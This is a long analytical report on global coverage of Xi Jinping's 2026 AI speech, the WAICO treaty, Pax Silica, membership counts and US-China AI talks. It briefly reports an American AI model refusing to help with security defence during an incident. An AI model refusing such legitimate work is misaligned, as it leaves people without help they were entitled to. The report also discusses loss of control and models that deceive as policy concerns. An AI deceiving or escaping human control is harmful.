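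Chinese official summaries were little better on this point. Xinhua's morning summary, which Global Times republished, had one clause on human control and nothing on the types of risk. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included the "inherent and secondary risks" and the warning systems, but left out the sentence on loss of control, which came between Xi's pledges and his closing promise of openness. The news report in People's Daily also left out that sentence, although the full speech appeared on the same page.

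State media published the sentence in both languages, so its absence from the ministry's summary doesn't show that Beijing was hiding it. The ministry also cut the line about a symphony, which it had no reason to hide. A journalist who worked from the summary would not have seen 失控 or its English equivalent, which may explain some of the omissions in foreign coverage.

English-speaking readers were more likely to find the sentence in specialist publications. Kaiser Kuo, host of Sinica, told listeners that the closing passage had been "rattling around in my head ever since". In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) called the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date and argued that the words of such speeches "are always chosen very carefully".

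### What specialists think Xi meant

Arcesati treated the reference to loss of control as new and important, but she doubted that it showed concern about alignment as AI safety researchers use the word. Her main evidence was an essay published the day before the speech in the Party's top theory journal, which included preserving human judgement and power in its idea of human control. By this standard, a society could lose control of AI even if every system followed its instructions, because people had stopped making their own decisions. She wrote that Western debates put more emphasis on existential risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

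Chinese institutions do discuss losing control of AI. On the day of the speech, Fudan University's AI governance centre released a report on artificial superintelligence at the conference, written by a team led by a philosopher (*"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released*, 2026). *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that warns about superintelligence, cites a 2025 news report in which a Chinese expert spoke of "existential risks" once models begin to deceive. This discussion makes it more plausible that Xi's advisers know the arguments, but we can't tell from it whether he accepts them.

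Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina forum that Xi gave AI safety a more prominent place than Chinese leaders used to. They would leave it to the end of their remarks or give it "a dutiful nod", but this time the types of risk and the early warning system were in the second of four main points. She also noted that Xi had said more about AI safety at a national science conference a few days earlier. She was probably referring to his speech of 8 July, in which, according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Lu saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the two speeches.

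Lu attributed the change to Chinese models having nearly caught up. While they lagged, she argued, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced models as somebody else's problem. Now China wants other countries to adopt its models and accept its leadership, so it has to show that it shares their worries. Lu left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic" and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

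The Asia Society report contains both the best support for Lu's view and the best evidence against it. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and wrote that a leading AI safety researcher had joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". But Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, wrote that his contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information. He wrote that Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as complying with rules, and that loss of control was "largely absent" from their priorities.

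Triolo and Graylin were partly describing different people. Triolo concentrated on research institutes that evaluate AI models, and Graylin agreed that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Graylin's evidence should probably count for more because it concerned the companies that build the models and the officials who regulate them, and these groups have more influence over what happens next. He expected proposals about loss of control to get little support in China, and thought cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI had better prospects.

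### Will China regulate more strictly?

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China made the most specific forecast. She expected China to regulate AI more strictly, starting with more testing of models' capabilities before release and tighter rules on what companies may release. She did not expect Beijing to give up open source. Her firm's later summary, *Regulating open source* (2026), makes the same two points.

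The speech supports this less directly than it seems to. Xi addressed his call for laws and emergency systems to all countries. His only comment about China itself was that it was "continuously improving" its laws and standards, which describes what it was already doing. His remark about judging the degree of regulation precisely also allows for light regulation. Still, Chinese officials look for instructions in a leader's speech, even one addressed to foreigners, so Schaefer may well be right about how they will read it.

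The Chair's Statement has something for each of the three analysts:

- For Schaefer, it proposes to "explore" sorting AI systems into categories and risk levels, which could lead to stricter rules for the riskiest ones.
- For Lu, it asks the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently, fit "necessary guardrails" to large models and deploy frontier models safely. Those are the models whose risks, in her account, Beijing used to treat as distant.
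- For Arcesati, it repeats the clause on human control but contains neither 失控 nor any mention of alignment. On agents, it asks for limits on what they may decide and for records of what they do.

The statement is not binding and came out during the conference, so it is weak evidence of a change in policy. China's internet regulator also issued an initiative on the global governance of AI agents that month. According to Sinica's summary, the initiative covers trust in agents and their ability to work together, and it is still unclear which Chinese agency is responsible for AI safety.

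Testing before release would need an agency or laboratory with the power to demand access to unreleased models. Triolo thought the Shanghai AI Laboratory had much of the technical skill for this, but he found little public evidence that it had the legal authority. Loke expected Beijing to keep exploring such tests while avoiding a blanket ban on open models. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights ten days after the speech, which fits her view and Schaefer's prediction about open source. Graylin wrote in August that the authorities were still focused mainly on information security and content, which suggests the stricter regime Schaefer forecast had not yet arrived.

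## What analysts said about rival American and Chinese groups

Xi's warning about loss of control applied to every country, but many analysts concluded from the same week in Shanghai that countries were dividing into two groups over AI, one around Washington and one around Beijing. Some meant that the two governments wanted different rules, others that the rest of the world was taking sides, and a few that the technology was splitting into incompatible systems. The two governments clearly disagree, but the evidence that other countries are taking sides is mixed, and there is little sign so far of a technical split.

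### Who said the world was splitting

George Chen of The Asia Group made the claim most plainly. In the subtitle of his newsletter article, *AI Diplomacy Divides the World* (Chen, 2026), he described a world of "rival camps" in which governments would probably have to pick one. The article is dated 16 July, but Chen almost certainly published it after Xi spoke, because it opens with Xi's line about a solo performance. Xi spoke on the morning of 17 July in Shanghai, when it was still the evening of the 16th in the United States.

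Chen was also the only analyst whom both AP and Reuters quoted on the speech. He was more cautious with AP than in his newsletter. He told AP that WAICO could be seen as an answer to Pax Silica and that the speech could signal to developing countries that China was a reliable partner.

The Asia Group advises companies on business and politics in Asia. Chen may be right, but the firm has an interest in the subject because companies need more of its advice if they fear a divided world. The people who praised the speech in Global Times also had interests of their own.

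Luca Salvemini, who publishes a newsletter called Foreign Affairs (not the American magazine), went further in *Two Symphonies, One World*. He wrote that WAICO was one of two poles in a system "bifurcating before our eyes", and that most of the planet was already choosing between them. But in the same article he called the contest for the Global South "far from settled" and pointed out that India had stayed out of WAICO, both of which are hard to reconcile with his main claim. His sources include Chen's newsletter, so his view was not entirely independent of Chen's.

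Salvemini relied heavily on Arindrajit Basu's May essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Basu said Chinese diplomacy was moving away from exporting infrastructure and the technical standards that come with it, and found the WAICO proposal "light on logistical and administrative details". In Salvemini's summary, Basu also argued that Washington's AI plan aimed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies but had no diplomatic agenda of its own. On that view, there would be a Chinese group but no American one. Basu wrote before 35 countries backed the AI Opportunity Statement in June, so the gap in American diplomacy is probably smaller now.

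Alfredo Montufar-Helu, the other analyst in the Reuters report, said nothing there about countries taking sides.

If countries do end up in separate groups, American restrictions may not be the only cause, because China might put up barriers too. The Hoover Institution lists a Financial Times article of 21 July by Zijing Wu and Ryan McMorrow, with a headline about Beijing consulting companies on how to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups. According to Graylin and colleagues, the Financial Times and Reuters both reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models and semiconductor technology.

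Later writers were more careful. *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, predicted something like the Cold War only if the two powers forced other countries to align exclusively with one of them. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) said of Pax Silica and WAICO that "neither is yet a settled bloc".

### How many countries had joined either side

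Most of this discussion relies on figures from Reuters, which reported that, by 17 July, 35 countries had supported the US-backed AI Opportunity Statement, 29 had signed the WAICO agreement, and only Kazakhstan had done both. Together, the two groups included 63 countries, so about 130 of the UN's 193 members, or two thirds, had joined neither.

The small overlap is evidence that countries were sorting themselves into two groups. If 35 governments had joined one list at random and 29 the other, on average about five would be on both (35 × 29 ÷ 193), and an overlap of one or none would happen less than 2 per cent of the time. Governments do not sign declarations at random, so the calculation shows only that something other than chance kept the overlap small.

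Pressure to choose is one possible explanation. Another is that the two groups appeal to different countries. WAICO offers training and access to technology, which a rich country with its own AI companies hardly needs. Such a country could stay out of WAICO without rejecting China.

The 130 countries outside both lists are stronger evidence against the idea of a divided world. Salvemini claimed that most of the planet was choosing a side, which cannot be right if two thirds of its governments had signed nothing. However, counting countries gives Dominica the same weight as Indonesia, and the United States and China, which sponsor the two groups, build the leading models. The count is therefore a better measure of diplomacy than of who controls the technology.

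Reuters attributed the point about overlap to "a person familiar with the U.S. position", who argued that most countries in Washington's framework had not endorsed Beijing's. That is true of 34 of the 35. The source matters because a Chinese official could have said just as accurately that 28 of WAICO's 29 signatories had not endorsed Washington's statement.

The comparison was also premature in mid-July, because WAICO's agreement had been open for signature for only one day and governments had barely had time to join both groups. The finding looks stronger a month later. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that WAICO had grown to 38 countries by then. A mid-August Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post still described Kazakhstan as the only country known to have joined both.

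| | Mid-July | With WAICO's later members |
|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 | 35 |
| WAICO | 29 | 38 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| At least one | 63 | 72 |
| UN members in neither | 130 | 121 |

Kazakhstan's government evidently saw no conflict between the two groups. Xinhua reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said at the conference that he appreciated China's leadership in founding WAICO and thought it could become a leading international institution. Reuters reported that Kazakhstan's membership in both groups had caused alarm in Washington, and IANS suggested that other countries might also join both. IANS described Kazakhstan as a member of Pax Silica, though the list Reuters had used in July was the AI Opportunity Statement.

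### A supply-chain pact, a declaration and a treaty

Pax Silica, the AI Opportunity Statement and WAICO are different kinds of thing, but news reports often present their membership figures as comparable.

| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Non-binding declaration | Joint statement | Treaty that founds an organisation |
| Main subject | Supply chains for chips, minerals and energy | Cooperation with Washington on AI | Training, access to technology and governance |
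| Began | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Participants | 25 by August | 35 | 38 |
| How a country joins | Signature | Signature | Signature, then ratification |

Which side looks bigger depends on which lists a writer compares. In July, Reuters compared WAICO's 29 with the 35 behind the statement, which put Washington ahead. A month later, The Next Web compared WAICO's 38 with Pax Silica's 25, which put Beijing ahead, and called the arithmetic "awkward for Washington".

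The number of members is a particularly poor measure of a supply-chain pact's strength, which depends on what the members make. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* points out that no country has everything it needs to build advanced AI, and that American laboratories depend on Taiwan. Adding one country that makes an essential component could strengthen Pax Silica more than adding ten that make none.

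The treaty may eventually be the most serious commitment of the three, but a government that has signed without ratifying has so far promised little. On 9 November a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua. The legislature had voted only three days earlier, so most of WAICO's members were probably no more tightly bound than the countries that had signed the American documents.

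American officials also conflated the AI Opportunity Statement with the Pax Silica Declaration. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* credits Michael Martina of Reuters with revealing, on 14 August, a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In the draft, officials cited the countries' commitment as "signature of the Pax Silica Declaration", which some of those countries had not signed. They wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that countries could not keep this commitment while belonging to "duplicative initiatives".

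The Egyptian news site Al Manassa reported that joining China's initiative could affect a country's "current or future participation" in Pax Silica, which would include countries outside Pax Silica that might want to join later. Outlook Business' *China or US* described the possible penalty as losing access to the American coalition.

The draft is the best evidence that Washington wants two exclusive groups. It also suggests that the groups did not yet exist, because officials would have no reason to tell partners to choose if the partners had already done so. The Next Web cautioned, as many reports did not, that the draft named neither China nor WAICO and that Washington had still not sent it about a month after WAICO's founding.

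Italy joined Pax Silica on 30 July, and the Italian site Decode39 wrote that for Rome the strategic choice "has already been made".

Beijing has taken a different public line. In a position paper for a July UN meeting, which The Next Web quoted, China said that countries had the right to "independently choose their paths" in digital technology. In November, Guo welcomed any country that wanted to join WAICO and set no condition about American agreements. Beijing loses little by this because it is trying to attract countries that already work with Washington, and it might be less open if it had the larger network to protect.

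### Analysts who expected overlap

Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, told Zheng that the future would be "a complex of overlapping technological networks and processes" rather than one global technological sphere. He thought China's biggest structural disadvantage was a lack of trust from the Global North. WAICO's membership fits that view, since it includes no major Western democracy.

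Paul Triolo told Zheng that the real contest was over which parts of the American and Chinese technology "stacks" developing countries adopt. A stack is the layers of technology an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications. A country could run a Chinese model on American chips in a data centre with Huawei equipment, and one could tell little about that mixture from which list its government had signed. Triolo expected China to do well because its products cost less and Huawei had already built much of the digital infrastructure in many developing countries.

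American and Chinese companies also use each other's technology. In the Asia Society report, Graylin wrote that Chinese laboratories still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. Kristy Loke cited the American AI platform Hugging Face, which used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for defence during a security incident involving OpenAI because an American model had refused to help. Loke took this as a sign that AI development in the two countries was not zero-sum. One incident is limited evidence for that conclusion, but it does show that American companies can turn to a Chinese model when it is useful.

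Download figures suggest the same. The Next Web reported that Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded three billion times in six months, compared with 418 million times for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. These figures don't measure the number of users, because automated systems may download a model many times. Still, developers can download Qwen whether or not their government has joined WAICO.

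Loke argued that by defining its policy around openness, Beijing was implicitly rejecting an arms race in which a lead of a few months decides everything. She thought the United States was so concerned with keeping its lead that it was losing on access, cost and influence. She recommended "selective coordination" with Beijing on shared risks.

Graylin set out two readings of WAICO:

- On the competitive reading, China built a parallel institution to set standards and make countries dependent on it before the UN could agree on anything binding. The absence of Western democracies was therefore intentional.
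- On the complementary reading, WAICO's programme of training and access to computing closely matches a Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed, so the two could work together.

He thought China intended WAICO to compete, but that its work would be complementary. He therefore wanted other countries to take part, as observers or in technical work, rather than boycott it. Separating motive from effect is sensible here, but his conclusion depends on WAICO doing what its founding documents describe, and it had not yet started any programmes that outsiders could judge.

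The 130 countries should not be treated as undecided between two camps, mainly because a government that wanted help with AI could look to the UN without signing anything in Shanghai or Washington. On 6 and 7 July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which Graylin describes as the first meeting of all UN members devoted to the subject. Governments there gave priority to building capacity, while most non-governmental groups put safety first. The rivalry still affects the UN, however. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the United States took part only at working level, with a speech about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

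In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer saw WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies. She thought its offer would appeal to countries that could not afford the best American models and did not want to follow rules written by others. But she would not believe it was gaining real traction until "a broader range of countries" had signed.

Two later articles discussed whether countries should choose a side. In *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?*, Bremmer (2026) called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubted that Washington should tie it to a choice between the United States and China. He argued that many governments already worry about depending on the United States and that Trump's policies may not last. In *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) described "two competing world orders" but thought that Southeast Asia could still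 avoid committing to either.

The membership lists support Wong and colleagues, at least for the region as a whole. At least seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica. BRICS is also divided. Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa are in WAICO, but Ng and Chan list India among Pax Silica's signatories. Xi promised AI cooperation centres to both ASEAN and BRICS.

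### How the predictions have held up since July

WAICO gained nine members in its first month, an increase of almost a third that brought the total to 38, but Guo gave the same total on 9 November. The pause is evidence against the idea that countries were in a hurry to choose between the rival groups. Interest may not have run out, though, because Guo was counting founding members and some governments may be waiting for the organisation to start work.

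Schaefer's test has had a mixed result. Newcomers such as Vietnam and Georgia make the list more varied, but it still includes no rich Western democracy.

In August, Graylin advised readers to watch over the next 90 days for a first substantive work programme and a request for observer status from any member of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies. Guo mentioned neither in November. He said China would "actively" push to get the organisation running, which means it was not fully running yet.

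#### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments moved closer on AI in the autumn. Xi visited Washington in late September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the governments had just held their first AI dialogue, although Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credits the summit with launching the dialogue but lists competition over technology among the issues the summit left unresolved.

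The most concrete result was a channel for warnings about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an AP report, says the two sides also scheduled an AI dialogue for November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, each side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

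The agreement to set up an AI safety channel fits Xiaomeng Lu's suggestion in July that safety might be one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests overlap. It fits Graylin's forecast less well, because he expected more progress on criminals and terrorists who misuse AI than on loss of control, and a channel for incidents involving a country's own models could cover both. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi had not used "super intelligence" in Shanghai.

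Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The rivalry also continued, with the United States tightening its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

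The talks are consistent with the idea of two groups, since rivals often negotiate because they expect to stay rivals. Graylin's model for cooperation was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which Washington and Moscow signed while leading the two blocs of the Cold War. But the talks make it harder for Washington to argue that its partners must keep away from a Chinese initiative on AI, since Washington has now set up its own initiative with Beijing.

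#### Possible Chinese limits on models

The July reports concerned limits on foreign access that Beijing was only considering. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to keep their models closed. He saw three possible explanations: officials had not yet told the laboratories, they disagreed among themselves, or they were considering something narrower than an end to open weights. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July is compatible with all three.

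Limits on China's best models could do more to create a real Chinese group than any other development under discussion. If Beijing exempted WAICO's members, governments would have a strong practical reason to join. If it exempted nobody, it would be withdrawing much of what it had offered the Global South.

#### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. Neither the United States nor China signed, so France and Canada were evidently willing to start an agreement on AI without either power.

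## Coverage in Asia, the Gulf, Africa and Latin America

Xi directed his pledges at developing countries, and analysts spent the following weeks asking whether those countries would side with him. Readers there often learned about the speech from news agencies in London (Reuters), Paris (AFP) or Beijing (Xinhua). An article in a Doha newspaper may therefore reflect the agency that supplied it more than opinion in Qatar.

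### Finding the agency behind an article

Qatar's Gulf Times ran the later version of Reuters' report and credited the agency above the text. Pakistan's Aaj TV ran the earlier version but credited Reuters only for the photograph. Photo credits are a poor guide to who wrote the text, since Gulf Times illustrated its Reuters report with pictures from both Reuters and AFP.

Arise TV's *Xi Unveils China’s Global AI Vision To Challenge US Dominance*, from Nigeria, is harder to trace to Reuters because it has a staff byline, Faridah Abdulkadiri, and she reworded most of it. But her points come in nearly the same order as those in the Reuters report by Chen, Hall and Baptista, and she quotes the same two analysts in the same words. Those quotations also contain invisible characters, which people don't type but which can survive when someone copies text from a web page. Aaj TV's copy of the Reuters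 report has similar characters throughout.

Abdulkadiri's rewording turned some of Reuters' interpretation into statements by Xi. Reuters wrote that Xi "outlined a vision" in which China would share its technology and lead work on standards, whereas Abdulkadiri wrote that he "said" China was ready to do so. She left out Reuters' remark that he avoided naming Washington. She also didn't mention that ten African countries had signed the WAICO agreement but Nigeria had not, which might have interested Nigerians more than the contest with the United States.

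Digital Pakistan, a technology site, quotes Xi as urging countries to "seize the rare and historic opportunity" of open-source AI. The extra "and" almost certainly comes from the early Reuters version. Digital Pakistan also changed "champion" of a new AI order to "rightful leader", a judgement that neither Xi nor Reuters had made.

Al Jazeera's *China's Xi says AI 'should not be a solo performance'* shows AFP's influence. It opens with a sentence very close to AFP's and cuts the quotation about human control at the same place. Al Jazeera's journalists added their own background, including American guidance from May on chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and the fact that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Gulf Times, which is also Qatari, presented the speech as a challenge to American dominance, while Al Jazeera presented it as an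 objection to dominance by any one country.

When Xinhua reported the signing of the WAICO agreement, it named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, an odd selection that includes Laos but leaves out Brazil. This list is the best clue that an outlet drew on Xinhua's report. *Indonesia Joins 28 Other Nations to Launch Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026), from the Indonesian state radio broadcaster RRI, and Fast Company Middle East's *29 nations establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* name the same five countries, and both credit Xinhua.

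Other articles do not credit Xinhua, so the evidence that they used its reporting is weaker. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) summarises a statement by Ethiopia's technology ministry, then adds that UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and describes the founding agreement. Addamah's *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (2026), published in Medafrica Times, gives almost the same facts in almost the same order. Addamah could have taken the first half directly from the ministry, but the background in the second half suggests that he used Xinhua's article, unless the ministry's statement also included it.

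The Oman Observer's *AI development can't be a solo performance by a single country* (2026) printed Xi's words from the official English version rather than from news agency accounts. The editors closed the quotation marks after his proverb about a single string, leaving the symphony line and a sentence beginning "Thanks to our" outside them. That sentence therefore reads as if the newspaper had helped to found WAICO.

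| Country | Outlet | Source of the text | What it emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Gulf Times | Reuters, credited | China as champion of a new AI order |
| Qatar | Al Jazeera | Largely AFP, with added background | No single country should dominate |
| Pakistan | Aaj TV | Reuters, credited only for the photo | China as champion of a new AI order |
| Pakistan | Digital Pakistan | Reuters, with a Foreign Office statement | The challenge to the US, and Pakistan's membership |
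| Nigeria | Arise TV | Reuters, reworded | China as a leader in AI governance |
| Indonesia | The Jakarta Post | AFP | No single country should dominate |
| Indonesia | RRI | Xinhua, credited | Indonesia as a founding member |
| Oman | Oman Observer | Official English text | Xi's own words |

The milder account also appeared in Pakistan, where the news site Nukta used AFP's headline about AI not being "dominated by one country" and an AFP photograph.

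### Reporting by China's neighbours

The Straits Times report, written by Lim and Lim from Beijing and Shanghai, began with Xi's call for more equitable access to AI. It described the exhibition, where Huawei showed a supercomputing cluster and a robot in a bow tie brewed tea. It also said China wanted to look like a more reliable partner than the United States, but placed this rivalry below equitable access, which Xi spent more time on. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but its main newspaper stayed closer to the speech than Reuters did, which is another reason not to infer an outlet's framing from its government's alliances.

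Another Singaporean outlet, CNA, returned to the speech six days later. *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) cites analysts who traced the phrase to an old Chinese narrative about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. That would help explain why a caption writer at DW thought Xi meant an injustice to China. Xi applied the phrase to the Global South in the speech, but a Chinese audience may well have heard both meanings.

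Nikkei Asia, a Japanese publication, put "AI diplomacy" in its headline. The phrase comes from George Chen of The Asia Group, who said officials now use it. He told the Straits Times the same thing, and AP and Reuters also quoted him on the speech, so four newsrooms in different countries relied partly on one consultant.

Nikkei added a regional angle, noting that the prime ministers of Thailand and Cambodia were both in Shanghai months after clashes on their border, and that Chinese state media had presented Beijing as helping to settle the dispute. It also noted that Xi had told the Politburo in April 2025 to "win superiority" in AI, which is hard to reconcile with the symphony metaphor. KrASIA, an outlet of the Chinese technology publisher 36Kr, also ran the report through a partnership with Nikkei.

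*Xi Jinping Says AI Development Should Be a Symphony* (Lee, 2026), published in South Korea's Financial News, named Reuters and AFP as sources. Lee began by writing that Xi "intends to establish an AI order led by China". Reuters had described how Xi presented China, and Lee recast that description as Xi's plan. Lee also wrote that the remarks "are widely seen as aimed at the United States", without saying by whom. The article appeared less than four hours after Xinhua's first bulletin, leaving little time for a wide consensus to form. On safety, Lee quoted Xi on the "secondary risks" of AI but left out the "inherent" ones.

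Chen and LaMattina of TaiwanPlus repeated Reuters' line about Pax Silica but also did interviews. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told them that from the US perspective, open Chinese models with advanced cyber capabilities would be "a huge concern". An exhibitor in Shanghai thought China could catch up with the best American models in "3.5 years", according to their transcript, but he probably said 三五年 ("three to five years"). Nobody in their report discusses what this would mean for Taiwan.

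### What founding members brought forward

*Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting* (Bland, 2026), published in the Times of Central Asia, led with Kazakh President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's bid to host WAICO's first meeting and its Central Asian office. Tokayev also asked members to agree on common standards for testing and certifying AI systems, a more specific safety proposal than any in Xi's speech. Bland noted that Turkmenistan had not signed. He reported that Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June, three weeks before it joined WAICO, and linked its membership in both to its long-standing policy of working with several powers at once.

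The newspaper Vremya also focused its report on Tokayev, who praised Xi's idea of a "community of shared destiny", then complained of a lack of trust between the major powers. A week later, Andrei Zhdanov gave Xi more space in the newspaper Novoye Pokoleniye, starting with Xi's questions about how people should live with thinking machines.

*Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Omirgazy, 2026), published in The Astana Times, treated membership as industrial policy. It quoted Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister who signed for Kazakhstan, as saying that countries now compete for talent, computing power, data and a say in the rules. This is a much more competitive view of AI than Xi's, and it came from a government that had just joined his organisation. The article also listed Egypt and Qatar among the signatories, but neither is on SESEC's list of members.

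Indonesian outlets also focused on their own country. Antara News, the national news agency, published *Indonesia joins China-initiated global AI cooperation body* (2026) on the morning of the speech. CNN Indonesia's explainer the next day, *Apa Itu WAICO Organisasi AI yang Didirikan China hingga Indonesia?* (2026), correctly put the number of countries involved at 29, including China.

In the Chinese-language newspaper Shangbao Indonesia, *中国成立世界人工智能合作组织 印尼等29个国家成为创始国* (2026) said that membership of WAICO could open up investment in the digital economy and that the organisation was founded within the framework of the United Nations. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises a Caixin report, correctly places WAICO outside the UN system. WAICO's agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is an independent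 organisation.

The most useful story about Indonesia appeared in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. In *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*, Yuniar (2026) showed how the US–China rivalry creates a practical problem for one government. She reported that a recent trade agreement obliges Jakarta to consult Washington before it enters digital trade pacts that could harm American interests. Analysts also warned that WAICO membership might limit Indonesia's access to American models. Yuniar's reporting is original, but both of her quotations from Xi match AP's translation, including "global cooperation". She also wrote that Xi gave his speech at WAICO's launch ceremony, but he gave it at the opening of the conference.

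Brazilian newspapers relied heavily on AFP. Estado de Minas' *Xi adverte que IA não deve ser dominada por um único país* (2026) is credited to the agency, and Jornal de Brasília's *XI adverte que IA não deve ser dominada por um único país* (2026) has the same headline. Correio do Povo's *Xi diz que IA não deve ser dominada por apenas um país* (2026) adds a local angle, Xi's plan for cooperation with BRICS, which includes Brazil.

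The left-wing site Brasil de Fato focused on the Global South instead. Its article *Xi Jinping pede que IA não crie ‘nova injustiça histórica’* (2026) quoted the warning about injustice in the headline and kept the word "new", which AP had dropped. Later that day, its *Com Brasil e China, 29 países oficializam Organização Mundial de Cooperação* (2026) named Brazil before China in the headline, though the article misdated the signing to Friday. Farinelli (2026), in *Brasil adere a iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, asked what membership would mean and cited the Brazilian foreign ministry, which described WAICO as favouring safe, ethical and human-centred AI. He called WAICO an initiative for "regulation", but its stated work is mostly training and access to technology.

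Cuba's state news agency, Prensa Latina, followed Beijing's account most closely. Its article *Xi Jinping anuncia medidas para fortalecer a governança global em IA* (2026) repeats Xi's claim that WAICO answers the call of the Global South.

Pakistani outlets had a national angle too. Digital Pakistan reported that Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar had signed the agreement and quoted his ministry's hope that it would help "bridge the digital divide". Two Pakistani commentators disagreed about what the country had joined. Hasan Muhammad, the Karachi columnist writing for a Chinese state outlet, saw a more representative order replacing unilateral rule. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst at a research institute in Islamabad, called the symphony line "a good line" in Asia Times (2026) and thought that training and cooperation centres met a real need, but he also saw "a fairly conventional exercise in great-power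 technology diplomacy". He wanted governments to engage with WAICO and judge it by whether the training places and centres materialise, a test that neither Reuters nor Global Times offered readers.

### India, which stayed out

The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) focuses on India's abstention from WAICO. It argues that this left New Delhi in a precarious position, because India was about to host a BRICS summit and many BRICS members had joined. It suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons for abstaining. The argument assumes that WAICO will matter, because otherwise India will have lost little by waiting.

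The Pioneer's *Xi Jinping calls for global AI cooperation*, a news report from New Delhi, contains a more serious error than most. It reports that Xi criticised export controls that "he said, could hinder innovation". Xi never mentioned export controls. The Pioneer attributed to him an explanation that AP's reporters had offered as their own.

### Costigan's argument about the audience

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought Western readers were judging the speech as if Xi had written it for them. She argued that Beijing was openly recruiting friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest". Her example was Xi's statement that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the cultural uniqueness of other nations. Officials in Washington would dismiss such lines, she wrote, "but they are not the target audience". Most countries have no company that builds leading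 AI models, and she expected them to give more weight to China's offer to protect them from exclusion.

The coverage gives her some support. Editors in Singapore and Brazil emphasized unequal access, which AP's early version barely mentioned. But Xi had little control over who relayed his message, and many people in his intended audience read Reuters' account, which focused mainly on Washington.

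Costigan also doubted the offer itself. China's claim to be a developing country is harder to believe as its economic power grows, and she found nothing in that month's government documents to show that Beijing would put diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. She gave the example of Taiwan, which is developing its own language model to depend less on Chinese data and models. The developers are using Taiwanese government data, the languages of the island's ethnic minorities, and traditional Chinese characters rather than the simplified ones used in mainland China. Xi praised this kind of cultural uniqueness, but Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

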